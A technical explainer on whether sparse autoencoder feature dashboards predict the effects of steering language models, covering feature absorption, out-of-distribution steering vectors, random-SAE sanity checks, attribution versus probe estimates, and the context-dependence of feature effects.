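Sometimes the feature someone pushes is only one of several that represent a concept. In feature splitting, a larger SAE divides a concept that a smaller SAE represents with a single feature, as with the eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Chanin and colleagues found a simple case in an SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Ablating either one would leave the other, so it might have little effect on a task that needs the letter in both forms. (Researchers can test for such substitutes by ablating several features together.)

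Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of split fairly harmless because both features are easy to find and describe. They are more concerned about feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some examples because a more specific feature activates in its place.

Their main example is a layer 3 feature that appears to detect words starting with "S". It works well on most such words but is inactive on "short". Another feature, which is active on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, is active instead. To find out whether this second feature also told the model about the first letter, the researchers took these steps:

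1. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, to recognise words starting with "S". This gave them a direction for the concept.
2. They compared the direction with the decoder direction of the "short" feature. The cosine similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of the value for the general "S" feature. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on "short" as the general feature usually was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the "S" direction.
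3. They ablated each active feature on "short" and measured the logit for "S" minus the average logit for the other letters. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect.
4. They removed the "S" direction from the "short" feature and ablated it again. It no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to combine directions in a single feature. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, each of length 1. With a separate feature for each, the SAE represents the word "short" using two active features with a total activation of 2. A single feature that points along both directions can produce the same vector with an activation of about 1.41. The penalty is then lower, whether it counts active features or adds up their activations.

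In a toy model with four concepts, Chanin and colleagues found that absorption depended on this kind of hierarchy. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. When they changed the data so that concept 1 appeared only alongside concept 0, the feature for concept 0 did not activate when concept 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the feature for concept 1 combined both concepts.

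Absorption occurred in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count included only cases where the general features were completely inactive and one other feature clearly had the largest effect, so it is probably too low.

For steering, absorption mainly explains why an ablation can fail. The "S" feature is already at zero on "short", so setting it to zero changes nothing, even though the model represents the word's first letter. Increasing the feature could still work, since in the toy model the general feature's decoder direction remained correct and only its encoder had learned the exception. Increasing the "short" feature also adds some of "starts with S", which a reader would have little reason to expect from a dashboard full of the word "short".

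### Outside the usual range

Residual stream vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have a typical length of about 35 at the point where Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the model. Adding a steering vector of length 35 at right angles to the original produces a vector of length about 49. The model rescales this vector to a standard length before each layer processes it, so the original content shrinks to about 71% of its usual size. A steering vector of length 70 would shrink it to 45%. Later layers might then receive a strong signal for the chosen feature but much less of the context they normally use with it. The dashboard can't show the effects of such a state if none of its texts produced one.

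SAEs can give misleading readings of unusual vectors. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) made a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They took 340 pairs of prompts, each with one answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. They passed this vector through an SAE to see which features it contained.

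The SAE produced almost the same output for the steering vector as for a vector of zeros. Its most active feature, number 4888, had an activation of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector. The second most active feature was also the same for both, with activations of 36.34 and 35.94. The steering vector was much shorter than normal residual stream vectors, so the encoder's bias affected the output more than the vector did.

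Making the vector longer did not solve the problem. Ordinary residual stream vectors share a component whatever the text, and the encoder's bias cancels it. For example, these vectors usually point strongly away from feature 4888, whose large positive bias brings the result to around zero. Subtracting one set of vectors from another removes this shared component, so the bias has nothing to cancel.

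A steering vector can also point away from a feature, but an SAE cannot represent this because its activations are never negative. Of the features that were active on prompts with or without the behaviour, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without it. The steering vector pointed away from one of these, feature 14004, but the SAE gave that feature an activation of zero. It instead gave a positive activation to feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The two features have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so moving away from one means moving towards the other.

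Anyone who steers a feature negatively can also add another feature, whose dashboard they may never have looked at. For example, pushing away from feature 14004 adds a good deal of feature 3517. Bal's opposite pairs are a more extreme form of the same problem.

Mayne and colleagues propose running both sets of ordinary vectors through the SAE, then subtracting the feature activations. This keeps the inputs within the normal range and allows negative differences, but each pair then includes the error from two reconstructions. Their experiments examine how an SAE decomposes a steering vector, not how a language model responds to one, so they are only indirect evidence that later layers handle unusual states badly.

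### How well do partly random SAEs perform?

A feature could also have a clear dashboard but little effect because the model makes little use of its direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard measures of SAE quality would reveal this. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on the same model activity. One version kept its random initial decoder directions, another kept its random encoder vectors, and the third, called "soft-frozen", could adjust each decoder direction only if its cosine similarity with the random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

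The results below are for SAEs with 73,728 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately one feature can classify texts by a concept such as sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
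| Frozen random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the editing test, the researchers might, for example, copy feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. They trained a mask to choose which activations to copy. The score averages two measures, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

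By that standard, the frozen random decoder hardly worked, and only the soft-frozen version matched the fully trained SAE. The soft-frozen version still had room to learn, since a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to another, learned direction. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31 to a learned direction, the editing score was still 0.681. So SAEs can do well on this test without moving their decoder directions very far.

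At layer 19, and in Llama 3 8B, the scores were also close. But the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, so the similar results may mean only that none of the SAEs edited the model effectively. Overall, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 editing comparisons and 21 of 30 probing comparisons.

The editing test also differs from ordinary steering because it can change many features at once. A large enough set of nearly random directions may contain a useful combination even if no single direction has a clear meaning. A good score on the test therefore doesn't show that someone can choose one feature by its dashboard and predict what steering it will do.

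The results for automatic labels bear more directly on dashboards. Labels for the soft-frozen SAE's features predicted with 88% accuracy where the features would be active, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE, although the test included no near misses. Bricken and colleagues had already found that labels scored well on a shuffled language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on random versions of the Pythia models had label scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models.

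Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, cites an earlier experiment by Makelov and colleagues that is more favourable to trained SAEs. The model had to work out which of two people receives something, and frozen random decoders did markedly worse than trained ones in a test of sparse control. This test is closer to steering with one feature than the editing test is.

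Longer training may also make a difference. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions were still close to their random starting points after 5% to 10% of training, although the reconstruction error had nearly stopped improving. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a similar pattern in a small model trained on arithmetic. The reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but SAEs trained from different random starting points kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes. The average best-match similarity between their decoder directions eventually reached 0.73, about 2.4 times the level for random directions. This agreement suggests that the SAEs are finding real structure in the model's activity, but later layers could still make little use of a direction that every SAE finds.

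## Can activation data alone establish a causal effect?

Activation data alone generally can't establish what steering a feature will do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved this for a broad class of models and measured how much it matters in four real models. They examined the common practice of finding features whose activations vary with some behaviour, such as answering correctly, and then steering or ablating those features to change the behaviour. Their proof covers every statistic that can be computed from a model's internal activity and outputs on ordinary prompts. It doesn't cover information from the model's weights, and one calculation with the weights estimates the effect well as long as the steering is not too strong.

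### Attribution

Let H be the residual stream at every token after the first, concatenated into one vector, and let F(H) be the output we want to change, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds Δ(H) to H. Δ(H) is the same on every prompt for steering but not for ablation.

The gradient, ∇F(H), lists how fast the output rises or falls as each entry of H increases. Multiplying the gradient by the change, entry by entry, and adding the products gives an estimate of the intervention's effect on one prompt. Guo and colleagues call the average of these estimates the intervention attribution, or attribution for short:

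α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

Here E means the average over prompts, and ᵀ stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up.

Attribution extrapolates from the output's initial rate of change, so it is accurate for small pushes but can be badly wrong for large ones. In the invented bridge example, pushing initially raises the log-probability of "bridge" by 0.90 per unit. For a push of 0.1, the attribution is 0.090 and the true increase is 0.089. For the example's push of 3, the attribution is 2.71 but the true increase is only 1.43. The log-probability could not have risen by more than 1.55, because "bridge" started at 21%.

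### Turning a correlation into a prediction

A correlation between a feature and a behaviour doesn't show how much steering with the feature will change the output. To get a number they could compare with attribution, Guo and colleagues measured how far the residual stream at each prompt's final token points along the feature's decoder direction. They then fitted a straight line, which they call a linear probe, to predict the output from this score.

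The probe coefficient, β, is the slope of the line. The implied change, ρ, is β times the average amount by which the intervention changes the score. For example, if the log-probability tends to be 0.5 higher on prompts where the score is one unit higher, β is 0.5. For an intervention that raises the score by two units, ρ is then 1. For a given score and output, rescaling the correlation between them also gives β. If the output has only two values, so does rescaling the difference between the average scores of the two groups.

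Researchers already had reasons to distrust such predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier amnesic probing experiments, which removed the information a probe had found in a model and measured the change in behaviour. The probe's performance didn't necessarily correlate with how much the model needed the information. Guo and colleagues proved that no statistic of this kind can establish a causal effect.

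### Models that agree on every prompt

Suppose a residual stream has two entries, x₁ and x₂, and there are only two natural prompts. Their vectors are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the model gives some token a logit of 2 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. Many functions fit these observations, including the three below.

| Response function | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (3, 0) | Effect of adding (0, 1) |
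|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + x₁ | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 + x₁ + 5x₂ | 2 | 4 | +5 |
| 1 + x₁ − 5x₂ | 2 | 4 | −5 |

Every correlation, average or significance test gives the same result for all three functions, because the observations are the same. But pushing along the second entry could have a positive effect, a negative effect or none. The prompts never vary in that direction, so they contain no information about the effect.

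The general proof uses the same idea:

1. Take the differences between the vectors of all natural prompts. The directions that can be built from these differences form a space, V. Any direction at right angles to V is one that no prompt explores.
2. Choose an unexplored direction, ζ, and one natural prompt with vector p. Define a second response function, F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − p).
3. On any natural prompt, x − p lies in V and is at right angles to ζ, so the extra term is zero. The two functions therefore give the same outputs on natural prompts, and every statistic has the same value for both.
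4. The gradient of F_ζ is the gradient of F plus ζ. If ū is the average change that the intervention makes, the attribution differs between the two functions by ūᵀζ.
5. If any part of ū lies outside V, let ζ be a multiple of that part. Making the multiple larger, smaller or negative gives every possible attribution.

The problem also applies to full-sized pushes, because their effect shifts by ūᵀζ too. Assuming that the model's response is smooth doesn't help, because a linear term adds no curvature.

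The argument extends one that *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) used to show that people can manipulate popular explanations of a classifier's decisions. It is also an instance of a more general result that *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites from Bareinboim and colleagues, who proved that, for almost all causal models, observations do not determine the effects of interventions.

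### How far the proof reaches

The result depends on which response functions are considered possible. The proof assumes that adding any linear term to a possible function gives another possible function. Strictly, this is false for log-probabilities, which can't exceed zero and so can't keep rising linearly. This matters little for a finite set of prompts, because a term that is linear near the prompts and levels off further away would change the attribution just as much.

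Background knowledge is a more important restriction. A reader who sees a dashboard full of texts about the Golden Gate Bridge may expect steering with that feature to produce more text about the bridge, because they assume that models usually use the directions that represent a concept. This assumption rules out many response functions, and it led to the right prediction in this case. The proof shows that activation data can't justify such predictions without the assumption, but it doesn't imply that they are usually wrong.

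The size of the corpus matters too. Guo and colleagues worked with groups of at most 11 prompts, and 11 points can span at most 10 dimensions. A single token's residual stream vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, which helps explain why, in the median case, at least 99.94% of the length of a steering push lay outside the spanned space. A dashboard's corpus can have millions of tokens, which might together vary in every direction at a single token, and the proof would then no longer apply in this form. The data still wouldn't completely determine the effect, since a smooth function can pass through any finite set of points with any slope at each one, but with more points it would have to bend more sharply.

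Interventions like the ones Bal used would supply the missing information. The gradient is an alternative that takes less compute and requires no intervention. It is computed from the weights of the later layers, which is the information that the activations lack. The top logits on a dashboard also come from weights, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### Three reasons for the gap

Once the gradient is available, Guo and colleagues can split the probe's error exactly into three terms:

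ρ − α = s + c − e

- The Stein residual, s, arises when the output responds in a curve. The slope of a line fitted across prompts then differs from the model's average sensitivity at those prompts.
- The omitted-variable term, c, arises when other parts of H usually change along with the score but the intervention leaves them alone, or when the intervention changes parts that the probe ignores.
- The edit-gradient covariance, e, arises when the intervention makes larger changes on prompts where the model is more sensitive, or less sensitive, than usual.

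Let γ be the average gradient. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, so α = ūᵀγ + e, where e is the covariance. Let v be the change in all of H that usually accompanies this score change on natural prompts. If the fitted line matched the model's average sensitivity, the probe would imply a change of vᵀγ. The change it actually implies, ρ, differs from this by s, so ρ = vᵀγ + s. Subtracting α from ρ gives s + c − e, where c = (v − ū)ᵀγ.

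Guo and colleagues give one small example for each term. The actual effects in the table below follow from the formulas.

| Natural values of H | Output | Intervention | Probe | Attribution | Actual effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| (X, X), where X varies | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variable |
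| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Edit-gradient covariance |

In the (X, X) example, the two entries of the residual stream are always equal, and the output depends only on x₂. Because the output rises by 1 whenever x₁ does, a probe that uses x₁ finds a perfect relationship, which wrongly implies that adding 1 to x₁ will raise the output by 1. Adding 1 to x₁ doesn't change x₂, so the output stays the same. Natural prompts can't reveal this, because the observations would be identical if the output depended on x₁ instead and the intervention did work.

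Feature splitting or absorption can link SAE features in much the same way by spreading one concept over several of them. The two entries could also belong to different tokens. For example, a feature might be active at the end of a prompt whenever the model has stored a fact earlier in the prompt, even though the answer depends only on the earlier copy.

With x³, the output is −1 at −1 and 1 at 1, so the fitted line has a slope of 1, while the curve's gradient is 3 at both points. The attribution is closer to the actual effect than the probe is, but it is still too low because the curve gets steeper beyond 1.

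In the x²/4 example, the intervention is an ablation. When H is 0, there is nothing to remove, and the gradient is also 0. When H is 2, the ablation removes 2 and the gradient is 1. The average change is −1 and the average gradient is 0.5, which multiply to −0.5, but the average of the products is −1. The probe happens to be right about the full ablation because its fitted line joins the outputs at 0 and 2, and the ablation moves H from 2 to 0. The attribution is twice the true effect. Attribution therefore isn't always more accurate for large changes, and researchers need to test it on real interventions.

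### The gap in real models

Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a public SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", giving the last letter of a word, and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure effects. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted to a whole task would mostly reflect differences between answers and prompt lengths.

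They selected features in several ways. Their main method, FDFI, scores how much each feature helps to predict the log-probability of the answer, while allowing for the fact that some features tend to be active together. For the features that FDFI selected, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. In a typical case, then, the probe overestimated the effect of a small push by a factor of between 22 and 36. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were both large, with median sizes of 58% to 92% and 41% to 59% of the coefficient. (The covariance term is zero for steering, which makes the same change on every prompt.)

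Coefficients from small groups of prompts are noisy, and noise could make them look too large. To check this, the researchers ran simulations in which the true coefficients equalled the attributions. For every model, noise alone produced a smaller gap between coefficients and attributions than the real one in all 20,000 simulations. The evidence for individual features was weaker, with a statistically significant gap for only 227 of 756 feature-task pairs.

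They then steered with a different set of features, the ones with the largest probe coefficients. They pushed the final token up and down by a quarter of the score's standard deviation and measured the average effect per unit of push. Attribution was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was in all 380 cases, and the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large. Attribution was nearly guaranteed to succeed here, because a gradient describes exactly the effect of tiny changes, and in the median case these pushes changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%.

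Attribution became less accurate as the pushes grew larger. When the researchers pushed by each feature's maximum activation, attribution had the right sign for 93% to 98% of features, depending on the model and the selection method. For 4% to 24% of features, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. At five times the maximum, the difference was this large for 65% to 74% of the features that FDFI had selected, and for 39% to 60% of those with the largest coefficients. Attribution may therefore be unreliable at strengths people use, since Templeton and colleagues clamped several of their features to five times the maximum.

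These figures may also overstate attribution's accuracy, because averaging a push up with a push down cancels the part of the error that depends on the square of the push. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, identify this quadratic part as the main source of error in gradient estimates of this kind. The errors could therefore be larger for someone who pushes a feature in only one direction.

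### Testing single ablations

The researchers also ablated one feature at a time, at every token except the first, and compared the result on each prompt with predictions from that prompt's gradient and from a probe. The errors below are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
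| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The sign results include only ablations that had some effect, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. This is why the probe does worse than chance. It uses only the final token, so it predicts no effect whenever the feature is inactive there. A feature that is active on "Turkey" but not on "speak" could strongly influence the answer, and the probe would still predict zero.

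A probe that covers the whole prompt is a fairer comparison. Guo and colleagues tried two such probes, which average over the prompt's tokens, and these rarely missed an ablation entirely. However, they had the opposite sign from the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, and the change they implied was still several times too large. The choice of token therefore explains many of the probe's wrong signs but not the whole gap.

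The ablations also show why the covariance term matters for sparse features. A sparse feature is inactive on most tokens, so its activation varies widely relative to its average, and averages alone poorly describe the effect of removing it. The covariance part of the attribution was larger than the part based on averages for 17% to 52% of the features FDFI had selected, and it sometimes reversed the sign.

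### Choosing which features to use

Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for this task and ranked feature 102779 first, but ablating it raised the probability only to 35.3%. Ablating feature 99439, which ranked 23rd, raised it to 40.3%, even though it changed the residual stream only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results well. The researchers chose only from examples where the features picked by attribution had the larger effect, so this example isn't independent evidence that attribution is better.

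Guo and colleagues made a more systematic comparison across 28 model-task pairs. For each pair, they found which of the features selected by FDFI had the largest effect per unit of push, then checked whether each ranking method had ranked it first. Choosing at random would succeed in about three of the 28 pairs.

| Size of push | Attribution | FDFI | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the score | 28 | 4 | 2 |
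| One maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Five maximum activations | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Attribution ranked features perfectly when steering was weak, but lost most of its advantage when steering reached five times the maximum activation. The rankings and the measured effects also came from the same prompts, which favors attribution.

The researchers addressed this by choosing sets of up to ten features on some prompts and ablating them on others. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by the probe coefficient. In 24 of the 28, they also had larger effects than the sets chosen by the difference between group averages.

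The comparison with FDFI was closer. Attribution did better in 23 of the 28 combinations and on average in three of the four models, but on Gemma 2 2B the FDFI sets had effects larger by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Across all the models, attribution was ahead by 0.49 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to 1.44 after allowing for the choice of tasks, so the experiment doesn't establish that attribution is better than FDFI. It does show that a method based on activations and outputs can sometimes find influential features, even though the proof rules out a guarantee that it will.

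This test counts any large change in the answer's log-probability as a success, whether the answer becomes more or less likely. The attribution sets were selected to maximise that same change. Someone who wants a model to discuss a subject, or to stop making a particular mistake, may need different features. The experiments also measured the probability of a known answer, not the content of freely written text.

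FDFI, correlations and probes all measure how a feature varies with success on a task. A person reading a dashboard instead looks at the top examples and guesses the feature's subject, which nobody did in these experiments. A reader might correctly guess that a feature concerns languages without knowing how many standard deviations an ablation would change the answer. The probe's 22-fold to 36-fold errors therefore do not estimate how wrong readers are about steering.

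### Attribution patching

Researchers used gradients this way before Guo and colleagues defined attribution as a target. The method grew out of activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two similar prompts and copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the answer to "John". The change in the two names' logits after patching shows whether the copied activity carries the information that distinguishes the prompts.

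The drawback is that each copy requires another run of the model. Attribution patching replaces all of those runs with one estimate for each piece of activity:

estimated effect = (value in the other run − value in this run) × gradient in this run

Calculating all the estimates together takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which works back from the output through the layers and takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary run. Nanda estimated that for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this would be about 30,000 times faster than testing every attention head at every token.

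Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the method to SAE features. They treated each feature's activation at each token as a separate piece of the model, and the SAE's error term as another. With a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they could estimate how much each feature contributes to the choice between "is" and "are". Where they had only one prompt, they estimated the effect of ablation by using zero as the other value. At one token, the estimate for feature i is

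estimated effect of ablation = −a_i × (d_iᵀ∇F)

where a_i is the feature's activation, d_i is its decoder direction and ∇F is the gradient at that token. A dashboard's example texts show a_i. They don't show d_iᵀ∇F, which measures how sensitive the output is to a push along the decoder direction. Unlike the top logits, this sensitivity takes account of the layers after the SAE, so it depends on the prompt.

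Marks and colleagues found these estimates accurate for features in most of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, but too low in its earliest layers. They got better results by averaging the gradient at ten points between the two values. In the bridge example, this would change the estimate for a push of 3 from 2.71 to 1.32, compared with a true increase of 1.43.

Estimates for other parts of a model have sometimes been much worse. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and actual effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the actual effects and tended to be about twice as large. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between estimated and actual effects for one robot-control model, π0.5. For one kind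 of change to the robot's instructions, the estimated effect was positive but the actual effect was negative.

Researchers can reduce these errors without testing every component. Zhang and Wang compute the quadratic part of the error with one extra gradient calculation and add it to the estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so a few real interventions can correct much of it.

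Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real interventions. In his experience, the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Overestimating an unimportant feature does little harm because the check will expose the error, but missing an important one is worse because nobody will check it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites evidence that attribution patching can miss effects that depend on saturated attention, where a small push barely changes how much one token draws on another but a large push could change it considerably.

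## Does a feature act the same way in every context, and can side effects be forecast?

In Gemma 2 2B, removing or adding the same feature usually changes the logits in different directions in different contexts. A dashboard gives each feature one label and one list of top logits, so it suggests a more consistent effect than the feature usually has. Before steering, researchers can partly forecast which features will have steadier effects and fewer side effects, but these forecasts don't cover what the effects will be about.

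### Comparing effects across contexts

Ablating a feature always changes the residual stream along the feature's decoder direction. Later layers process this change along with the rest of the prompt, so the effect on the logits can vary in both direction and size between prompts.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure how much the direction varies. For each feature, they took these steps:

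1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active at the token where the model is about to answer.
2. Replace the residual stream vector at that token with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model and record the logits.
3. Do the same with the feature's contribution removed from the reconstruction.
4. Subtract the logits in step 2 from those in step 3. This gives one list of logit changes per context.
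5. Scale each list to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and compute the cosine similarity between every pair of lists.

Because both runs use the reconstruction, the difference between them comes from the feature and not from the SAE's error. The main statistic is the mean pairwise cosine:

C = [ sum of cos(v_i, v_k) over all i ≠ k ] / [ n(n − 1) ]

Here v_i is the direction of the logit change in context i, and n is the number of contexts. C is 1 if the feature always changes the logits in the same direction and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. Hoang and colleagues say a feature has one shared direction, which they call a directed ray, if C is at least 0.80. A cosine of 0.80 between two directions is an angle of about 37 degrees.

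In an invented example, a feature is active on texts about France, and removing it affects only the logits for "France" and "French".

| Context | Change in "France" | Change in "French" | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in the country of | −4 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| People in Lyon mostly speak | 0 | −3 | (0, −1) |
| Camembert comes from | −3 | −4 | (−0.6, −0.8) |

The three cosines are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so C is 0.47 and the feature fails the test. But someone who had read the feature's dashboard and the prompts could have predicted all three effects fairly well. A low C means no fixed list of tokens describes what the feature does. This is a serious problem for the top logits panel, which is a fixed list, but a less serious one for a reader who takes the prompt into account.

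C can also be low when the effects follow a simple pattern. If a feature changes the logits in one direction in half the contexts and in the opposite direction in the rest, C is close to zero or slightly negative, although all the effects lie on one line. FEGA therefore also tests whether the effects lie on one line, form a few separate groups, or stay within a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues give each feature the most specific description that fits. They call the geometry "unresolved" if the effects are spread over many dimensions, and "undefined" if the evidence doesn't support any description.

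### Features for facts and features for operations

Hoang and colleagues asked whether a feature's consistency depends on what the feature does. They borrowed two terms from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer is the address of one. They call a feature value-like if it concerns a fixed piece of information, such as which country a city is in, and pointer-like if it concerns an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word or applying a rule.

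They looked for pointer-like features with four tasks, using 50,000 examples of each that Gemma 2 2B answered correctly:

- In the copying task, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time.
- In the labelling task, the prompt pairs sets of words with labels (for example, "produce" and "smell" go with "find"). The model has to spot one of these sets among other words and give its label.
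- In the rule task, the prompt gives rules about made-up categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to complete one for a new character.
- In the translation task, the prompt gives some translated words and then a new word to translate. This task is a hybrid, because the answer also depends on vocabulary that the model already knows.

They chose features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of a task's examples and that met a similar requirement within groups of prompts sharing a template or set of demonstrations. This produced 239 selections across the four tasks and three types of SAE, including 57 from the translation task. Some features were selected for more than one task.

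The researchers used the value-like features that a trained mask selected in an editing test like Korznikov and colleagues', where the fact to change was a city's country. They analysed the features with at least eight usable contexts. The three types of SAE differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features.

| Features | SAE type | Analysed | One shared direction | A few dimensions | Unresolved | Undefined |
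|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like | All three | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 (1.3%) | 74 (31%) | 159 (67%) |
| Value-like | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.1%) | 1,078 (14%) | 1,860 (24%) | 4,760 (62%) |
| Value-like | TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36%) | 277 (24%) | 441 (38%) |
| Value-like | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30%) | 452 (26%) | 759 (43%) |

(The table leaves out 26 value-like features whose effects lay on one line with both signs or formed separate groups.)

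A single shared direction was very rare in both groups, and no rarer for operations than for facts. But the effects of value-like features stayed within a few dimensions much more often. This makes sense, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require the model to raise different logits, so a feature that helps with copying in general can't work by always promoting the same tokens.

The many undefined cases limit what we can conclude about structure, but they don't make shared directions more common, since an undefined feature has already failed the test for a shared direction. The threshold is a bigger worry, because features with mean cosines of 0.75 and 0.05 both fail, even though steering with the first might be quite dependable.

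The value-like group is also very broad. The mask kept 12,900 of the ReLU SAE's roughly 65,000 features, about a fifth, which seems too many for all of them to concern the countries that cities are in. Some of the inconsistent features may therefore have had little to do with that fact. The proportions could also differ for other layers, models or prompt formats, because all the SAEs were for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and the prompts had rigid formats.

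### Inconsistent features can still matter

The pointer-like features did affect the answers. Hoang and colleagues ablated, all at once, the features selected for a task, just before the answer, and left the SAE's error term in place. Accuracy started at 100% because they had kept only examples that the model answered correctly. Ablating the TopK SAE's nine features for the labelling task reduced accuracy to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

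The selected features did more damage than the matched ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. The loss ranged from 4.3 percentage points, for copying with the ReLU SAE, to 82.1 points, for rules with the Matryoshka SAE. These figures are for whole sets, so they don't show that every feature in a set was necessary.

A dashboard could describe such a feature well and still leave a reader unsure how to steer with it. If the examples all show repeated sequences, the reader might correctly predict that ablating the feature will make the model worse at copying. The effect of turning the feature up in a prompt with nothing to copy is much harder to predict, and the top logits won't help, because the right tokens depend on the prompt.

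### The size of an effect depends on the token

Ablation effects also vary in size from token to token. Researchers often measure a feature's effect at the token where it is most active, which is usually the first example on its dashboard. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) points out that the SAE determines which token this is. Two SAEs with nearly the same feature can therefore lead researchers to measure it at different tokens.

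Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, changing one training choice in each, such as the learning rate or the order of the texts. The shared starting weights made it possible to match features between SAEs. A feature's most active token was the same in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% by chance.

Noël then ablated the features and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. When Noël used each SAE's own top tokens, disagreement between SAEs about particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variance in effect size. When Noël used the same tokens for all six SAEs, this share was indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma 3 1B, the same change reduced the share from 11.9% to 2.4%.

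An earlier version of the paper concluded that causal importance isn't a property of the feature, but Noël withdrew this conclusion after controlling for the token. The result is reassuring about the features, but measuring them at a single token can still be misleading, because an ablation that has a large effect on a dashboard's first example may have a small effect on the tenth.

### Forecasting stability and side effects

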